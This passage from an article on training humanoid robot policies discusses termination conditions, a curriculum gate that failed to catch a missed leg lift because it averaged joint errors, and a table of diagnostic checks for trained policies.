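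The full design followed the tai chi about as accurately as a policy trained only for tracking, but training time rose from about 2,500 rounds to about 16,000.

The finished robot took 0.69 seconds on average to reach a stable standing position, while five other systems took between 1.57 and 6.71 seconds. These averages cover only successful recoveries, so they don't show how often each system succeeded. Lei and colleagues point out that getting up quickly can wear out motors and endanger people nearby.

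Their window may have the same loophole as the fixed window in *Stubborn*. If the robot stays upright while the athlete in the recording crouches, the difference in shoulder height could trigger the three-second tolerance and let the robot skip a short crouch without ending the episode. Counting how often the tolerance begins while the robot is still on its feet would show whether this happens.

### Passing the test without doing the task

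A robot can also pass a test without doing what the designer intended, as the skateboarding robot did when it shuffled along without breaking any rule. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that was supposed to stand on one leg and lift the other by copying a reference motion. Its lifting hip missed the target by 59 degrees, but the robot still passed the test of whether it was ready for a higher lift.

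The test was a curriculum gate. It made training harder by increasing the size of the leg lift whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees), but it never ended an episode.

The average covered ten joints and the whole length of the motion. A miss of 59 degrees is 1.03 radians. If one joint misses by that much for 30% of the motion, it adds only

0.3 × 1.03 / 10 ≈ 0.03 radians

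to the average. The recorded average was between 0.06 and 0.07. For the hip alone to push the average above 0.25, it would have had to miss by about 8.3 radians, which is more than a full turn. The gate therefore couldn't detect any physically possible failure of that joint.

The log showed that the program raised the difficulty seven times, each time about as soon as its rate limit allowed, and that the gate never blocked an increase. Bora recommends recording how often a gate blocks an increase, because a gate that always lets the robot through gives no information about its skill.

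Requiring the robot not to fall didn't help either, because a robot that keeps both feet on the ground never falls. Early termination has the same limitation, since a failure condition can rule out falling but can't make the robot lift its leg.

Averages cause the same problem in termination rules. A rule that ended episodes when the average error exceeded 0.25 radians would never have ended one for the missed leg lift. *BeyondMimic* avoids this by checking the height of each hand and foot separately.

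Bora suggests replacing the average error with the largest error among the joints the motion uses, and adding a direct test of the result. For the leg lift, the raised foot has to carry less than 1 newton for part of the motion and reach a minimum height. These tests suit a curriculum gate or a final evaluation. If used as failure conditions, they might end nearly every episode early in training, so a designer would have to introduce them gradually.

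Better tests would have revealed this problem but not fixed it. The reference pose put the robot's centre of mass 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot, so a robot that copied it exactly would have fallen over. Bora tried seven changes to the rewards, starting states and exploration, but none produced a real lift. The solution was to lean the supporting leg by about 20 degrees and send the corrected motion directly to the joints as a default. This kept the other foot off the ground even without learned corrections.

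The study covers one training run of one simulated robot, so it doesn't show how common such failures are, but the arithmetic of averaging applies to any robot with many joints.

### Checks for a trained policy

Four checks help to tell these faults apart:

| Check | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Test with termination switched off | The robot falls and stays down | No training data from fallen states |
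| Start tests from failed states | The robot recovers from some poses but not others | Too narrow a range of training starts |
| Count endings by cause | Most episodes reach the time limit, but few complete the task | Too much reward at stake, or a test that misses the purpose |
| | One failure condition never triggers | A condition that can't detect the failure |
| Vary the threshold | A small change greatly alters the behaviour | A limit that is too tight or a policy that exploits its edge |

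If a robot survives but doesn't do its task, the designer can raise the task reward well above the level that makes the risk worthwhile and train again. If the robot then starts to attempt the task, it was probably avoiding the risk. If it still doesn't, the designer should look for a loophole, an impossible target or a lack of early practice.

When a failure condition never triggers, the designer can put the robot into the forbidden state by hand and check that the condition triggers immediately. Bora also recommends running the reference motion through a test before training. One gate in that study required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but at half size the reference motion kept it in the air for only about 30%. A failure condition with the same flaw would end the episode even if the robot copied the reference perfectly.

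These tests should run without the random variation that helps a policy explore. Bora's training log recorded a foot height of 61–69% of the target, but only because random ankle movements had tipped the foot onto its toe while it was still carrying weight. Without the variation, the policy didn't lift the foot at all.

Push tests also need random timing. Bora first pushed all the simulated robots at the same moment after a reset, when they were all at the same point in their stride. From one side, a push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2 metres per second knocked over only 50%. With random timing and results pooled over all directions, the weaker push knocked over 3% of the walking robots and the stronger one 47%. Each direction still needs its own result, because a weakness on one side may not show up in an average.

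A designer who varies the threshold should score all the resulting policies with the same test. The choice of test can also change the ranking. In *Stubborn*, the fixed window did better when recovery meant returning to within 15 cm of the recording, but the random wait did better when the limit was 25 cm.

Varying the threshold can also show that it was too strict for early training. Lei and colleagues trained a robot to do a sideways flip with strict limits from the start, and its reward stalled at 7.8. When they began with looser limits and tightened them later, the reward reached 54.6. For example, they let the height of the robot's central body part differ from the recording by up to 50 cm at first, and by up to 30 cm later.

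If termination thresholds change during training, the program should save their current values along with the neural network. Bora found that a speed curriculum had reached 1.7 metres per second but restarted at 1.0 when the next stage of training loaded the saved network, and then stayed there for 2,000 rounds. A termination threshold that reset in the same way would change both the states the robot practises in and the implicit penalty for failing, without the designer changing anything.
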